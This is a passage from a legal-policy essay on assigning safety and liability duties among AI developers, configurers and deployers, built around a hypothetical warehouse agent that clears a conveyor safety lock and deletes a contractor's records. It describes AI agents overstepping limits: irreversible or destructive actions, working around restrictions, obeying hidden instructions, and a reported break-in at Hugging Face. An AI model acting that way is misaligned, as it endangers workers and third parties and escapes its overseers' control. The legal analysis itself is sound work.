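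A laboratory would rely heavily on that reasoning. It did not give the agent permission to release locks, and it cannot inspect the warehouse. But a developer that hosts its model can check more than the designer of a steel structure. When an agent calls a hosted model, the request normally includes descriptions of the tools the agent can use. The laboratory could in principle scan those descriptions for functions such as releasing a safety lock, and ask the configurer what other protection is in place. Privacy terms might restrict such scanning, and it would miss a lock release triggered by a tool called "update job status". A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot scan the descriptions at all.

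Justice Gaudron added in the same case that courts must judge what is reasonably practicable by what was known at the time. A developer's duty therefore grows as evidence accumulates. A developer might have a good defence for the first accident of its kind, but a much weaker one after a hundred customers had reported the same error.

Developers' more basic objection is that no one can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The same model may draft letters, write software and schedule repairs, and its developer may never hear of most of these uses. Under section 6, a risk is disregarded if the supplier shows that the case in which it would arise could not reasonably have been foreseen.

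Whether a developer could have foreseen what an agent did depends on how broadly the conduct is described. No developer would predict that an agent would clear a contractor's lock on a particular conveyor, but almost any could predict that an agent would sometimes take an irreversible step because it had wrongly concluded that a task was finished. The developer could test for that in simulated offices, warehouses and hospitals without knowing who its customers were. It could also foresee that an agent might delete data nobody asked it to delete, work around a restriction, or obey instructions hidden in a document.

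The civil courts have accepted a similar argument about injuries. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion, which badly burned a boy. The House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the explosion did not have to be. A criminal court applying section 6 would not have to follow *Hughes*, but it would also have to decide how specifically the harm must be foreseeable.

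However, a developer that can foresee harm only in general terms can take only general precautions. The laboratory could make the model ask for confirmation before irreversible steps, publish the model's error rates and tell customers not to rely on it as the only barrier between a person and a machine, but it could not tell the warehouse which button was dangerous. Developers might also respond to being held accountable by issuing warnings so broad that nobody reads them.

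### When an agent's act has no guilty party

The debate in the United States is mostly about a different problem, whether anyone is criminally liable at all. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, lawyers asked whether anyone had committed a crime. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks an agent may do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted from a Bloomberg report in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

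Criminal law is difficult to apply here because it combines an act with a state of mind. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, requires proof of intent. A person who breaks into a hospital's computers normally commits the act and has the intent. An agent may perform the same act, but a court cannot convict it because it is not a legal person. The developer may have intended only to sell a useful product, and the user firm may have asked only for a routine task, in which case neither intended a break-in.

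Civil claims may fail as well. A negligence claim usually requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. If the developer and the user firm had both taken reasonable care, the victim would bear the loss.

Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. LawAI, a legal research institute, says, for example, that developers and some deployers have the most control over whether powerful systems fall into the wrong hands, but that existing law may still let them avoid liability when a malicious user misuses or alters a model.

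The size of the gap is in doubt. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the common law was "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he also saw a role for state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. But Ohm agreed that the need to prove intent could limit criminal cases, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a defendant must pay even if it took reasonable care.

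British safety law has less of a gap where an agent creates a physical danger, because Section 3 requires neither intent nor a wrong committed by the agent itself. Weil's warning applies more strongly to a break-in that exposes files without endangering anyone, because safety law does not cover that harm.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that developers should bear more of the cost of harm, and compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that can create large risks even when people are careful. Using AI is no longer uncommon, so the comparison fits better if the relevant activity is developing frontier models, which only a few firms do. The comparison is also stronger for a model that could help someone attack a power grid than for one that misreads a maintenance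 note.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, has argued against leaving AI liability to state courts and legislatures. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he believes that differing state rules would hold back innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that AI norms are too new for existing tort law. The concern about new norms is reasonable when courts have to decide what counts as careful training. Strict liability partly avoids this problem because a court would not have to judge the training, although it could still have to decide whether the model caused the harm. However, small developers might find strict liability even more expensive than differing state rules.

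### American proposals to make developers pay

Some politicians who oppose new AI regulation still want developers to pay for harm. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The reasoning, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains it, is that liability gives a company a direct financial incentive to find risks and build protections before it releases a system.

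On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It would expand the 1986 hacking law to do this, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*.

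Roll Call reported that Hawley planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. His plan would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Stanciuc instead describes the developer's failure as not placing reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills.

The wording matters because recklessness usually means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk, whereas a firm can fail to set reasonable limits through carelessness. Under a recklessness standard, a laboratory could even benefit from not testing its model, because it would know less about the danger.

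Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act the same month. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Under the draft, a developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. An injured person would therefore not have to find out what went wrong during training, which is a major advantage when the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

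A model bill from an advocacy group makes a similar argument but applies only to disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability on frontier developers if their models caused any of the following, either in one event or over any 12-month period:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injuries to at least 500 people
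- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- property damage of at least $1 billion.

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. All the frontier developers in a chain would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. The developers would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that released a model for download would remain strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified versions. It could not defend itself by arguing that the model had "acted on its own".

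The bill exempts firms that build on or use a model, on the grounds that smaller companies have little ability to test or fix it. This is a good reason not to make them pay for a hidden flaw in the model, but a poor one for exempting a firm that connects the model to a power station without safeguards. Such a firm could still be sued for negligence.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

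Its liability clause, the CLAIM Act and the Future of Life Institute's bill create an obligation to pay. None of those provisions would let an inspector order a laboratory to fix a model before it caused harm. The AI LEAD Act similarly relies on liability as the incentive and does not prescribe steps for developing AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The Hawley-Murphy bill adds criminal penalties, but it too imposes liability for incidents, in its case hacking. Its standard for developers still implies a precaution, since a laboratory would have to limit its models' hacking abilities to be safe from prosecution.

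The SAFE AI Act's evaluators are closer to safety inspectors, because they could find a fault before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, asked Congress for something similar at the September hearing. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn wanted developers to give qualified independent researchers the same access as employees throughout development.

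Other drafts do use the language of duty. The Trump America AI Act would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). In ordinary negligence law, however, a person can usually sue for breach of a duty of care only after suffering damage. A later Senate draft would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That power would make the draft more like safety law, though blocking a whole model is a drastic remedy for a fault that affects one type of task.

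### The developer's position in the conveyor case

In the first version of the conveyor case, a British prosecutor would have a weaker case against the laboratory than against the warehouse operator. The laboratory did not know about the conveyor and did not give the agent access to the lock. Section 6 might not apply to a hosted model, so the prosecutor would probably have to rely on section 3. Even a section 3 prosecution might fail if the laboratory is abroad.

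Whether the laboratory is accountable could depend on what it knew. Suppose its tests show that the model wrongly treats one repair in 1,000 as finished. A warehouse with 400 repairs a year would then have 0.4 false completions a year. Given the warehouse's 1-in-200 yearly chance of an accident, about one false completion in 80 would injure someone. The laboratory could measure how often the model makes the error, but only firms that know the warehouse could estimate how often the error injures someone, and both rates are needed to work out how dangerous the agent is.

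The developer also has a chance to act before anyone gets hurt. Across 1,000 warehouses, there would be about 400 false completions and five accidents a year. A developer that asked its customers to report false completions would therefore receive far more warnings than one that waited for injuries. If it had those reports, released an update that doubled the error rate and told nobody, it would struggle to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. If it had published the error rate, warned customers about irreversible actions and announced the update in advance, it would have a good defence.

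The American proposals would have very different results for the technician. The Hawley-Murphy bill probably would not apply, because the agent used an account with permission to clear the lock, which is hard to call hacking. One injury is also far below the threshold in the Future of Life Institute's bill. Even if that bill combined unrelated accidents over a year, reaching an expected 500 injuries would take about 100,000 warehouses with the same risk. The CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act's clause look more useful, because they might let the technician recover compensation from the laboratory without proving it was careless.

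In the second version, the agent deletes the contractor's records and causes a £400,000 loss. British safety law would not hold the laboratory responsible for that. The deletion probably would not count as hacking either, since the account had permission to delete records and nobody intended the damage. The contractor might have a claim against the laboratory under the CLAIM Act or the SAFE AI Act if the final wording covered purely financial losses. The laboratory would then pay for a loss made possible by a permission that the software house had granted and the warehouse operator could have refused.

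## The case for the firm that configured the agent

Both versions of the conveyor case depend on the software house having given the agent permission to clear the lock and delete the records. With narrower permissions, the model could have made the same mistake about the repair and the conveyor would still have stayed off.

The main reason for making the configurer the duty holder is that it gives the agent the power to do particular things. A laboratory sells a general ability to read, plan and write requests, while the configurer chooses the agent's tools, such as one that books visits and another that changes the status of a job. It also arranges the credentials that determine which records and machines the agent can reach. It can set limits, such as how many jobs the agent may close in an hour, and decide which actions need a person's approval.

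These controls work even when the model is wrong, because the program around the model can refuse a request before it reaches the contractor's system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes keeping an agent's privileges to a minimum, through controls outside the model, as one of the main compliance challenges for agents. It advises the firm that provides an agent to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The laboratory could not write this inventory, but the software house could write most of it before its first sale.

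The software house can also fix the problem once for all its customers. Suppose it has 50 customers with the same risk and spends £20,000 rebuilding the product so that the agent cannot clear locks. Technicians then release the locks themselves, at £2,000 a year per warehouse, so the total cost in the first year is £120,000. If every accident cost £2 million, the change would prevent £500,000 of expected harm a year. If only one accident in ten were fatal and the rest were average long-absence injuries, it would prevent about £67,000 a year. The first-year cost would be 1.8 times that benefit, still within the ratio of three that HSE uses as a rule of thumb for workers.

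### The installer's duty

The closest equivalent in safety law to the firm that configured the agent is the installer. Under section 6(3) of the 1974 Act, anyone who erects or installs an article for use at work must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the way they install it does not make it unsafe when people at work set, use, clean or maintain it. If a machine leaves the factory safe but an electrician wires its emergency stop to the wrong circuit, section 6(3) makes the electrician's firm answerable for the wiring.

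For an agent, this means a prosecutor would not have to show that the model was defective or explain why it misread a job, because an unnecessary power to clear locks is a fault in the installation. The customer also cannot take over the installer's duty by promising in writing to take precautions, because section 6 allows that only for designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers.

The wording is harder to apply to software. The duty covers articles that someone installs in premises where people will use them at work. An agent hosted on a remote server may not be an article, and it is not obviously in any premises. A prosecutor would probably do better to treat the conveyor as the article and argue that the software house installed a new control on it. The technician was maintaining the conveyor, so the duty would then protect them directly. The weak point in this argument is that the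 software house connected the agent to a job system that already controlled the lock, and never touched the conveyor itself.

Section 26 of Australia's model Act fits better. It applies to businesses that install, construct or commission plant, and it protects people nearby as well as those using the plant. Commissioning means setting something up and testing it before normal use, which fairly describes connecting an agent to a customer's systems and running trial jobs. Australian law also counts anything connected to plant as part of the plant.

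Both duties suit a machine that an installer bolts down and leaves, but a software house can keep changing an agent's tools and instructions for as long as the customer subscribes. An update that added a lock-release tool a year later might count as a new installation. Section 3 applies either way, because running and updating agents is part of the software house's undertaking. Prosecutors used section 3 against EGS, which had fitted the electrical parts of the gates. Section 6(3) would have been little use to them because it covers the safety of people at work, and the victim was a child.

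### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

European law comes closer to a duty written for firms that configure agents. The definitions in the amended AI Act, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), classify firms by what they do. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A downstream provider builds its own or another firm's model into an AI system. In the conveyor case, the laboratory is the provider of the model, the software house is the downstream provider of the agent, and the warehouse operator is the deployer because it uses the agent.

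If the agent is legally classed as "high-risk", most of the duties fall on its provider. As the provider, the software house would have to manage the risks, design the agent so that people can oversee it, and complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. Regulators can enforce these duties before anyone is hurt. They also apply to foreign firms that sell in the EU, so a configurer in California could not escape them as easily as it might escape British safety law.

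A firm can also become the provider of someone else's system. Under Article 25, that happens if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of any other system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider documentation, warnings about known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception is hard to defend on safety grounds, because it lets the firm that knows most about the system's faults stay silent when someone else puts the system to a high-risk use.

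It is also unclear how much change counts as "substantial". Under the Act, a change qualifies if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) compares this with the EU's Machinery Regulation, whose test is whether an unplanned change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. That test is easier to apply to an agent that gains the power to clear a lock, since the new power plainly creates a hazard. In June, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the chain.

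The European Commission has suggested a numerical test for changes to the model itself. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. A configurer that only writes instructions and connects tools does no training, so it would never reach that threshold, however dangerous the tools were. Its responsibility therefore has to come from the rules on AI systems.

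Article 26 gives the user firm several duties if the system is high-risk. The warehouse operator would have to follow the instructions for use and put competent, trained people with real authority in charge of the oversight that the configurer must make possible. It would have to keep the agent's logs for at least six months, if it controls them, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using the agent. If it had reason to think the agent was dangerous even when used as instructed, it would have to suspend its use and alert the supplier and the authorities.

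None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, and by October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

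### Agents that nobody sells for a high-risk use

Whether a system is high-risk depends heavily on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A firm selling a general-purpose agent might therefore hope to avoid the high-risk rules by never mentioning a high-risk use.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales material promoted them. DLA Piper (2026) thinks this effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. However, the draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the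 AI Act means.

A provider that clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses can stay out of the high-risk category. If a customer then instructs the agent to screen job applicants, the customer becomes the provider under Article 25 of the EU AI Act and may have no right to the original firm's help. Even a small employer could take on a provider's legal duties this way.

The conveyor case exposes a different gap, because the software house might have no high-risk duties under the AI Act even though its agent could restart a machine with someone inside it. Maintenance planning in a warehouse is not one of the uses listed in Annex III, so the agent would probably be high-risk only if it were intended as a safety component of a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment. Under the July amendments, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce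 risks to people or property. Their preamble excludes systems meant solely for automation, convenience or efficiency, which is how the software house would describe its agent. An inspector could reply that the definition also covers a component whose failure endangers people. That argument might work for a tool built to release locks, but it is weaker for an agent sold to book repairs.

### The AI LEAD Act

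In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill with a similar rule, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified an AI system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use.

National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a substantial modification means a deliberate change to a product's purpose, use, function or design that the developer has not authorised. AI laboratories sell their models for customers to connect to tools. So if the software house were only a deployer of the laboratory's model, connecting a lock-release tool might count as an authorised change, leaving the firm free of liability.

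But the bill also defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes or produces an AI system, and the agent is arguably a separate system. On that reading, the software house is the agent's developer, and an injured technician could sue it for a defective design. A court would have to decide whether the software house had made a new product or was operating an existing one.

### A Harvard proposal based on animal law

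Jordi Weinstock, who lectures at Harvard Law School, has proposed sorting agents by how dangerous they are and how firmly someone controls them. He developed the idea with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the AI scientist Josh Joseph. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he gives each combination a canine name:

| | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear owner** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Pit bull: a military AI system |
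| **No clear owner** | Fox: an agent that spread rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Wolf: an agent that empties a stranger's crypto wallet |

The proposal draws on medieval English law. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes that law as regulating dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerating foxes and having wolves hunted down. The Charter of the Forest of 1217 contains something close to a modern safety duty. Every three years, officials inspected dogs in the royal forests to check that their owners had cut the dogs' claws to stop them chasing deer. An owner who had not done so owed three shillings, whether or not the dog had caught anything.

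The configurer strongly influences where an agent falls in this scheme. Weinstock says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, and the configurer often connects the payment tool. He also suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner, which the configurer is well placed to attach.

The scheme is less helpful for choosing among several known firms. Under it, the warehouse's agent counts as a pit bull because it is dangerous and has businesses behind it, but a pit bull has a breeder, a trainer and an owner. Under animal law, the owner or keeper is usually liable, which in the conveyor case would be the warehouse operator. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) likewise draws on England's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species strictly liable. The paper suggests a similar law for users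 who lose control of an agent they know is dangerous, but accepts that users may not know this if the bad behaviour is random and rare.

There may also be fewer ownerless "wolf" agents than it seems. Farrar gives the break-in at Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI was running those agents and still owned them after losing control. Weinstock gives a better example, a chain of thousands of agents delegating to one another in which nobody can trace an action back to a person. He raises the possibility of letting such agents sue and be sued. That could give a victim a defendant, but an inspector would still need a firm that could switch the agent off.

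### Small configurers and firms that configure for themselves

The firm that configures the agent is often the smallest in the chain. A software firm with ten employees may build on a model from one of the world's richest companies and sell to a national warehouse operator. The small firm cannot retrain the model, and a single serious claim could bankrupt it.

This is a stronger objection to making the configurer pay for all the harm than to making it take precautions. Removing a permission costs £20,000 in the example above, and HSE does not let a firm leave out a precaution because it can't afford it. A business too small to check what its agent can do near a conveyor should not connect the agent to it. But a small firm needs information from the laboratory. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical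 access the suppliers will give. A configurer whose product is not high-risk has to get what it can through vendor terms.

Under the AI LEAD Act, if a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer is liable in its place and can then seek repayment from it. An injured technician could recover from the warehouse operator if the software house were the agent's developer and had gone bankrupt, but the operator would recover very little from the bankrupt firm.

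A second difficulty is that there may be no separate firm that configured the agent. The Harvard Gazette notes that a layperson can now "vibe code" an agent by describing it to an AI model that writes the program. A maintenance manager could connect an agent to the contractor's job system in an afternoon, without a software firm.

In that case the duty can pass to whoever does the work. The AI Act counts a business that builds a system for its own use as a provider, and *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) gives the example of a company that turns an open-source model into an internal tool under its own name. If the warehouse operator configured its own agent, it would be both provider and deployer, and in Britain it would already have its section 3 duty. The duty would still apply, but the technician would be less protected, because a specialist that has configured 50 agents is more likely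 to notice a dangerous permission than a manager configuring their first.

Responsibility is harder to assign when two firms share the configuration. The software house might supply a menu of tools with lock release switched off, and the operator might switch it on. The operator then made the dangerous choice, but the software house let it do so with one click, and decided whether to show a warning and whether to include an approval step with the tool. If the duty belonged only to "the configurer", each firm could say that the other had done the configuring.

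### The software house in the conveyor case

In the first version, a British prosecutor would have a much better case against the software house than against the laboratory. The software house knew that its agent worked with conveyor maintenance and had permission to clear a safety lock. Section 6(3) might not cover software, but section 3 probably would.

The software house's best defence would be that the contractor's system offered only one kind of account, in which closing a job also cleared the lock. The software house could not change that system, but it could have made its own program hold every request to close a job until the technician confirmed that the repair was finished and everyone was clear of the machine.

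The software house could also reduce a danger that the warehouse operator might never notice. If a model update began to rank urgent repairs below routine ones, a fixed rule in the program could send every report labelled as dangerous straight to a person, however the model ranked it. The rule would miss dangerous faults that nobody had labelled, so the laboratory would still need to correct the model. The software house also can't see whether the person approving the agent's requests reads them, so only the operator can supervise that.

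In the second version, the software house has no more duty under British safety law to protect the contractor's files than the operator has. The contractor probably has no contract with the software house either, so it would have to prove negligence to recover the £400,000, and English courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence claims. The precaution would have been even easier than the one for the lock, because an agent that books visits and closes jobs never needs to delete a record.

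## The case for duties held by every firm at once

Suppose a safety inspector visits the warehouse a month before the accident. She can see technicians working inside the conveyors, but she has to ask the software house to learn that the agent can clear the safety lock. Only the laboratory can tell her how often the model mistakes an unfinished repair for a finished one. If the law gives the duty to only one of these firms, she can order that firm to change what it does, but she has no power over the others.

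Under a shared duty, she could order each firm to fix the part it controls. Safety law often works this way already. In *EGS*, prosecutors charged three firms over one pair of gates. Australian legislators have written the most detailed rules on how such duties interact.

### How the Australian model Act shares a duty

Section 14 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act bars anyone from transferring a duty to another person. The warehouse operator can pay the software house to do its safety checks, but is still in breach if the checks don't happen.

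Section 16 deals with concurrent duties, which several firms hold over the same risk at once. It works in stages:

- More than one person can have the same duty at the same time.
- Each must meet the standard in the Act even if another person has the same duty. The operator therefore has no defence in showing that the software house should have acted.
- Each keeps responsibility for its own duty, and must carry it out to the extent that it has the capacity to influence and control the matter.
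- That capacity includes any power the firm would have had but for an agreement purporting to limit or remove it.

The third rule makes each firm fully responsible as far as its influence and control extend, rather than giving it a percentage of the duty. SafeWork SA's *Primary duty of care*, guidance from the South Australian regulator, gives the example of a labour-hire company that sends workers to a host business, where both firms are responsible in this way. The host can put a guard on a machine, for instance, and the labour-hire company can refuse to send anyone until it does.

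The fourth rule could matter a good deal for AI. If the laboratory promised its customers never to look at the descriptions of their agents' tools, an Australian court could still treat it as able to look, because only its own promise stood in the way.

Section 46 addresses the scattering of knowledge across firms by requiring those with duties over the same matter to consult, cooperate and coordinate with one another, so far as is reasonably practicable. Failing to do so is an offence even if nobody is hurt. In the conveyor case, the operator would have to tell the software house that people work inside the machines, and the software house would have to tell the operator and the contractor what the agent's account can do. A laboratory with thousands of business customers could not meet with each of them, but it could publish error rates, announce updates and give customers somewhere to report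 mistakes. Safe Work Australia already tells businesses to consult other duty holders when they assess the risks of AI.

Finally, section 272 voids any contract term that purports to exclude, limit, modify or transfer a duty under the Act. If the laboratory's terms said that the customer accepted all responsibility for safety, the laboratory's own duty would not change. Firms can still agree which of them will do a particular job.

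None of these sections imposes a duty on a firm that doesn't already have one. A prosecutor would first have to show that the laboratory had a duty, perhaps as a designer of plant, but it remains doubtful whether a hosted model counts as plant.

British law has a narrower rule on cooperation. Regulation 11 of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 requires employers who share a workplace to cooperate, coordinate their precautions and tell each other about risks. That covers the warehouse operator and the contractor. The software house and the laboratory have no staff in the building, so regulation 11 probably does not apply to them, although section 3 of the 1974 Act may.

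### Four kinds of employer on an American worksite

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the federal workplace safety regulator in the United States. Its *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999) sets out when inspectors may cite several employers for one hazard. A citation is a formal finding that an employer has broken the rules, and it usually carries a fine.

Inspectors first decide whether an employer fits one or more of four categories:

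- A **creating** employer caused the hazardous condition.
- An **exposing** employer has employees who are exposed to it.
- A **correcting** employer works on the same site and is responsible for fixing the hazard, usually because it installs or maintains safety equipment.
- A **controlling** employer has general authority over the site, including the power to correct violations or make others correct them.

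They then ask whether the employer did enough, which depends on its category. A controlling employer, for example, does not have to inspect as often as the firm it hired or know as much about the trade.

The policy's worked examples show that a firm can't always meet its duty just by passing a problem on. In one, a subcontractor's employees clean around a large unguarded hole in a plant. The subcontractor has no authority to install guardrails, so it asks the plant's operator to do so, and the operator refuses. OSHA would still cite the subcontractor, because the subcontractor could have given its employees harnesses. In another, a firm damages the guardrails on the eighth floor of a building and has no authority to repair them. It avoids a citation because it keeps everyone away from the edge and reports the damage to the controlling employer.

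A firm can have control even if its contract disclaims it. In one example, a construction manager's contract says it has no right to enforce safety rules, but the manager does set the schedule. A subcontractor asks to start later, once the guardrails are up, and the manager refuses. OSHA treats the manager as a controlling employer and would cite it for the refusal.

The firms in the conveyor case would probably fall into these categories:

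| Firm | Likely category | What an inspector would ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Exposing | Could it have discovered that the agent could clear the lock, and did it protect its technician? |
| Warehouse operator | Controlling, and perhaps creating | Did it take reasonable care to find and prevent the hazard? |
| Software house | Creating, if the policy reaches it | Did it take effective steps to keep people away from the danger? |
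| Laboratory | Probably none | |

The contractor does badly under this test. An exposing employer must correct a hazard if it has the authority to do so, and the contractor owns the job system that accepted the agent's command.

The firms further up the chain are harder to classify because the policy is about worksites. OSHA says an architect who inspects a building project and reports hazards, but cannot make anyone fix them, is "little more than a supplier of architectural services". The software house has a stronger connection to the hazard than the architect does, since it granted the permission that let the agent clear the lock. The laboratory is less involved in the site than the architect.

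Another gap is that only an exposing employer can be cited under the General Duty Clause, which covers hazards without a specific standard. Inspectors can cite the other three kinds of employer only for breaking a standard. OSHA has such a standard for conveyors. Its lockout rules require workers to isolate a machine's power before servicing it, and a software lock alone would probably not satisfy them. But if an agent endangered workers in a way that no standard covered, OSHA could cite only the firms whose own employees were at risk.

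The policy still stands and was on OSHA's website in August 2026. Safety+Health, a trade magazine, reports that it has survived numerous court challenges over more than two decades. In *Acosta v Hensel Phelps* (2018), a federal appeals court upheld OSHA's power to cite a controlling employer, relying on a doctrine that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. It said it was not reopening earlier decisions based on the doctrine, but a challenge in another part of the country might now have a better chance.

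### When hiring an expert is enough

A shared duty could become absurd if every firm had to check everything the others did. The High Court of Australia's *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012) suggests a limit on how much each firm must check.

Baiada processed chickens and used contractors to catch the birds and bring them to its plant. Bartier Perry's *Work health and safety* recounts that in 2005 a contractor without a forklift licence accidentally killed another contractor while loading chickens with a forklift at a farm. Prosecutors charged Baiada under Victoria's safety law, which is separate from the model Act but also limits duties to what is reasonably practicable. Baiada argued that it was entitled to rely on its contractors' expertise.

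The jury convicted Baiada, but the trial judge had not explained clearly enough that finding the company in control was only the first step. According to a case note from the High Court of Australia, jurors also had to consider whether engaging the two contractors was sufficient, and to acquit unless prosecutors had proved beyond reasonable doubt that it was not. Victoria's Court of Appeal accepted that the direction was poor but upheld the conviction because it found no substantial miscarriage of justice. The High Court quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial.

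This case carries limited weight because, as Griffith University law professor Johnstone points out, the court decided it largely on a procedural point. The court did accept in passing that a firm without the expertise for a job may sometimes have no practicable way to do more than hire an expert.

The warehouse operator could use that argument about the model, because it cannot measure how often a language model misreads a completion note and it hired a firm that should know. The argument is much weaker for the lock, because the operator knows as much as anyone about people working inside conveyors and can easily ask whether the agent can start one. The software house can reasonably rely on the operator to say where people are working, but not to work out which permissions the software house's own product needs.

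A firm that relies on an expert also needs one with the right expertise. A software company that has built fifty office agents may be very good at its job but know nothing about isolating machinery.

### A licensed volcano and a licensed model

The litigation over Whakaari, or White Island, in New Zealand tests when a firm has too little control to share a duty. The facts come from the summary of the High Court of New Zealand's decision in *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (2025). Whakaari is an active volcano. Whakaari Management, a company run by the family that owns the island, licensed tour companies to take paying visitors to the crater. The volcano erupted on 9 December 2019 with 47 people on the island, killing 22 and seriously injuring the other 25.

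New Zealand based its safety law largely on the Australian model. In *WorkSafe New Zealand v Whakaari Management Limited* (2023), the District Court convicted the company under section 37, which covers a business that "manages or controls" a workplace. It dismissed an alternative charge under section 36, the primary duty of care. The company had to pay a fine of NZ$1,045,000 and reparation of NZ$4,880,000.

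The High Court of New Zealand quashed the conviction in February 2025. The appeal judge held that the company had a duty to make the tours' workplace safe only if it had the power to manage or control that workplace actively and in practice. A firm with that power would have the duty even if it never used the power, but giving people permission to enter bare land did not amount to such a power.

The company had very few powers over the tour companies. It could end a licence only after a material breach, and it had no practical way of discovering one. It could not tell the tour companies to stay away on a given day without a reason, and it learned how many people had visited almost a month later. WorkSafe, the regulator, pointed to the licences' safety conditions, such as requiring visitors to have a gas mask and a hard hat. The judge thought it would be perverse to treat those as proof of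 control, because an owner could then avoid the duty by imposing no conditions. He added that even if the company had held the duty, it would not have breached it, since it could reasonably rely on the public emergency authority to assess the volcano.

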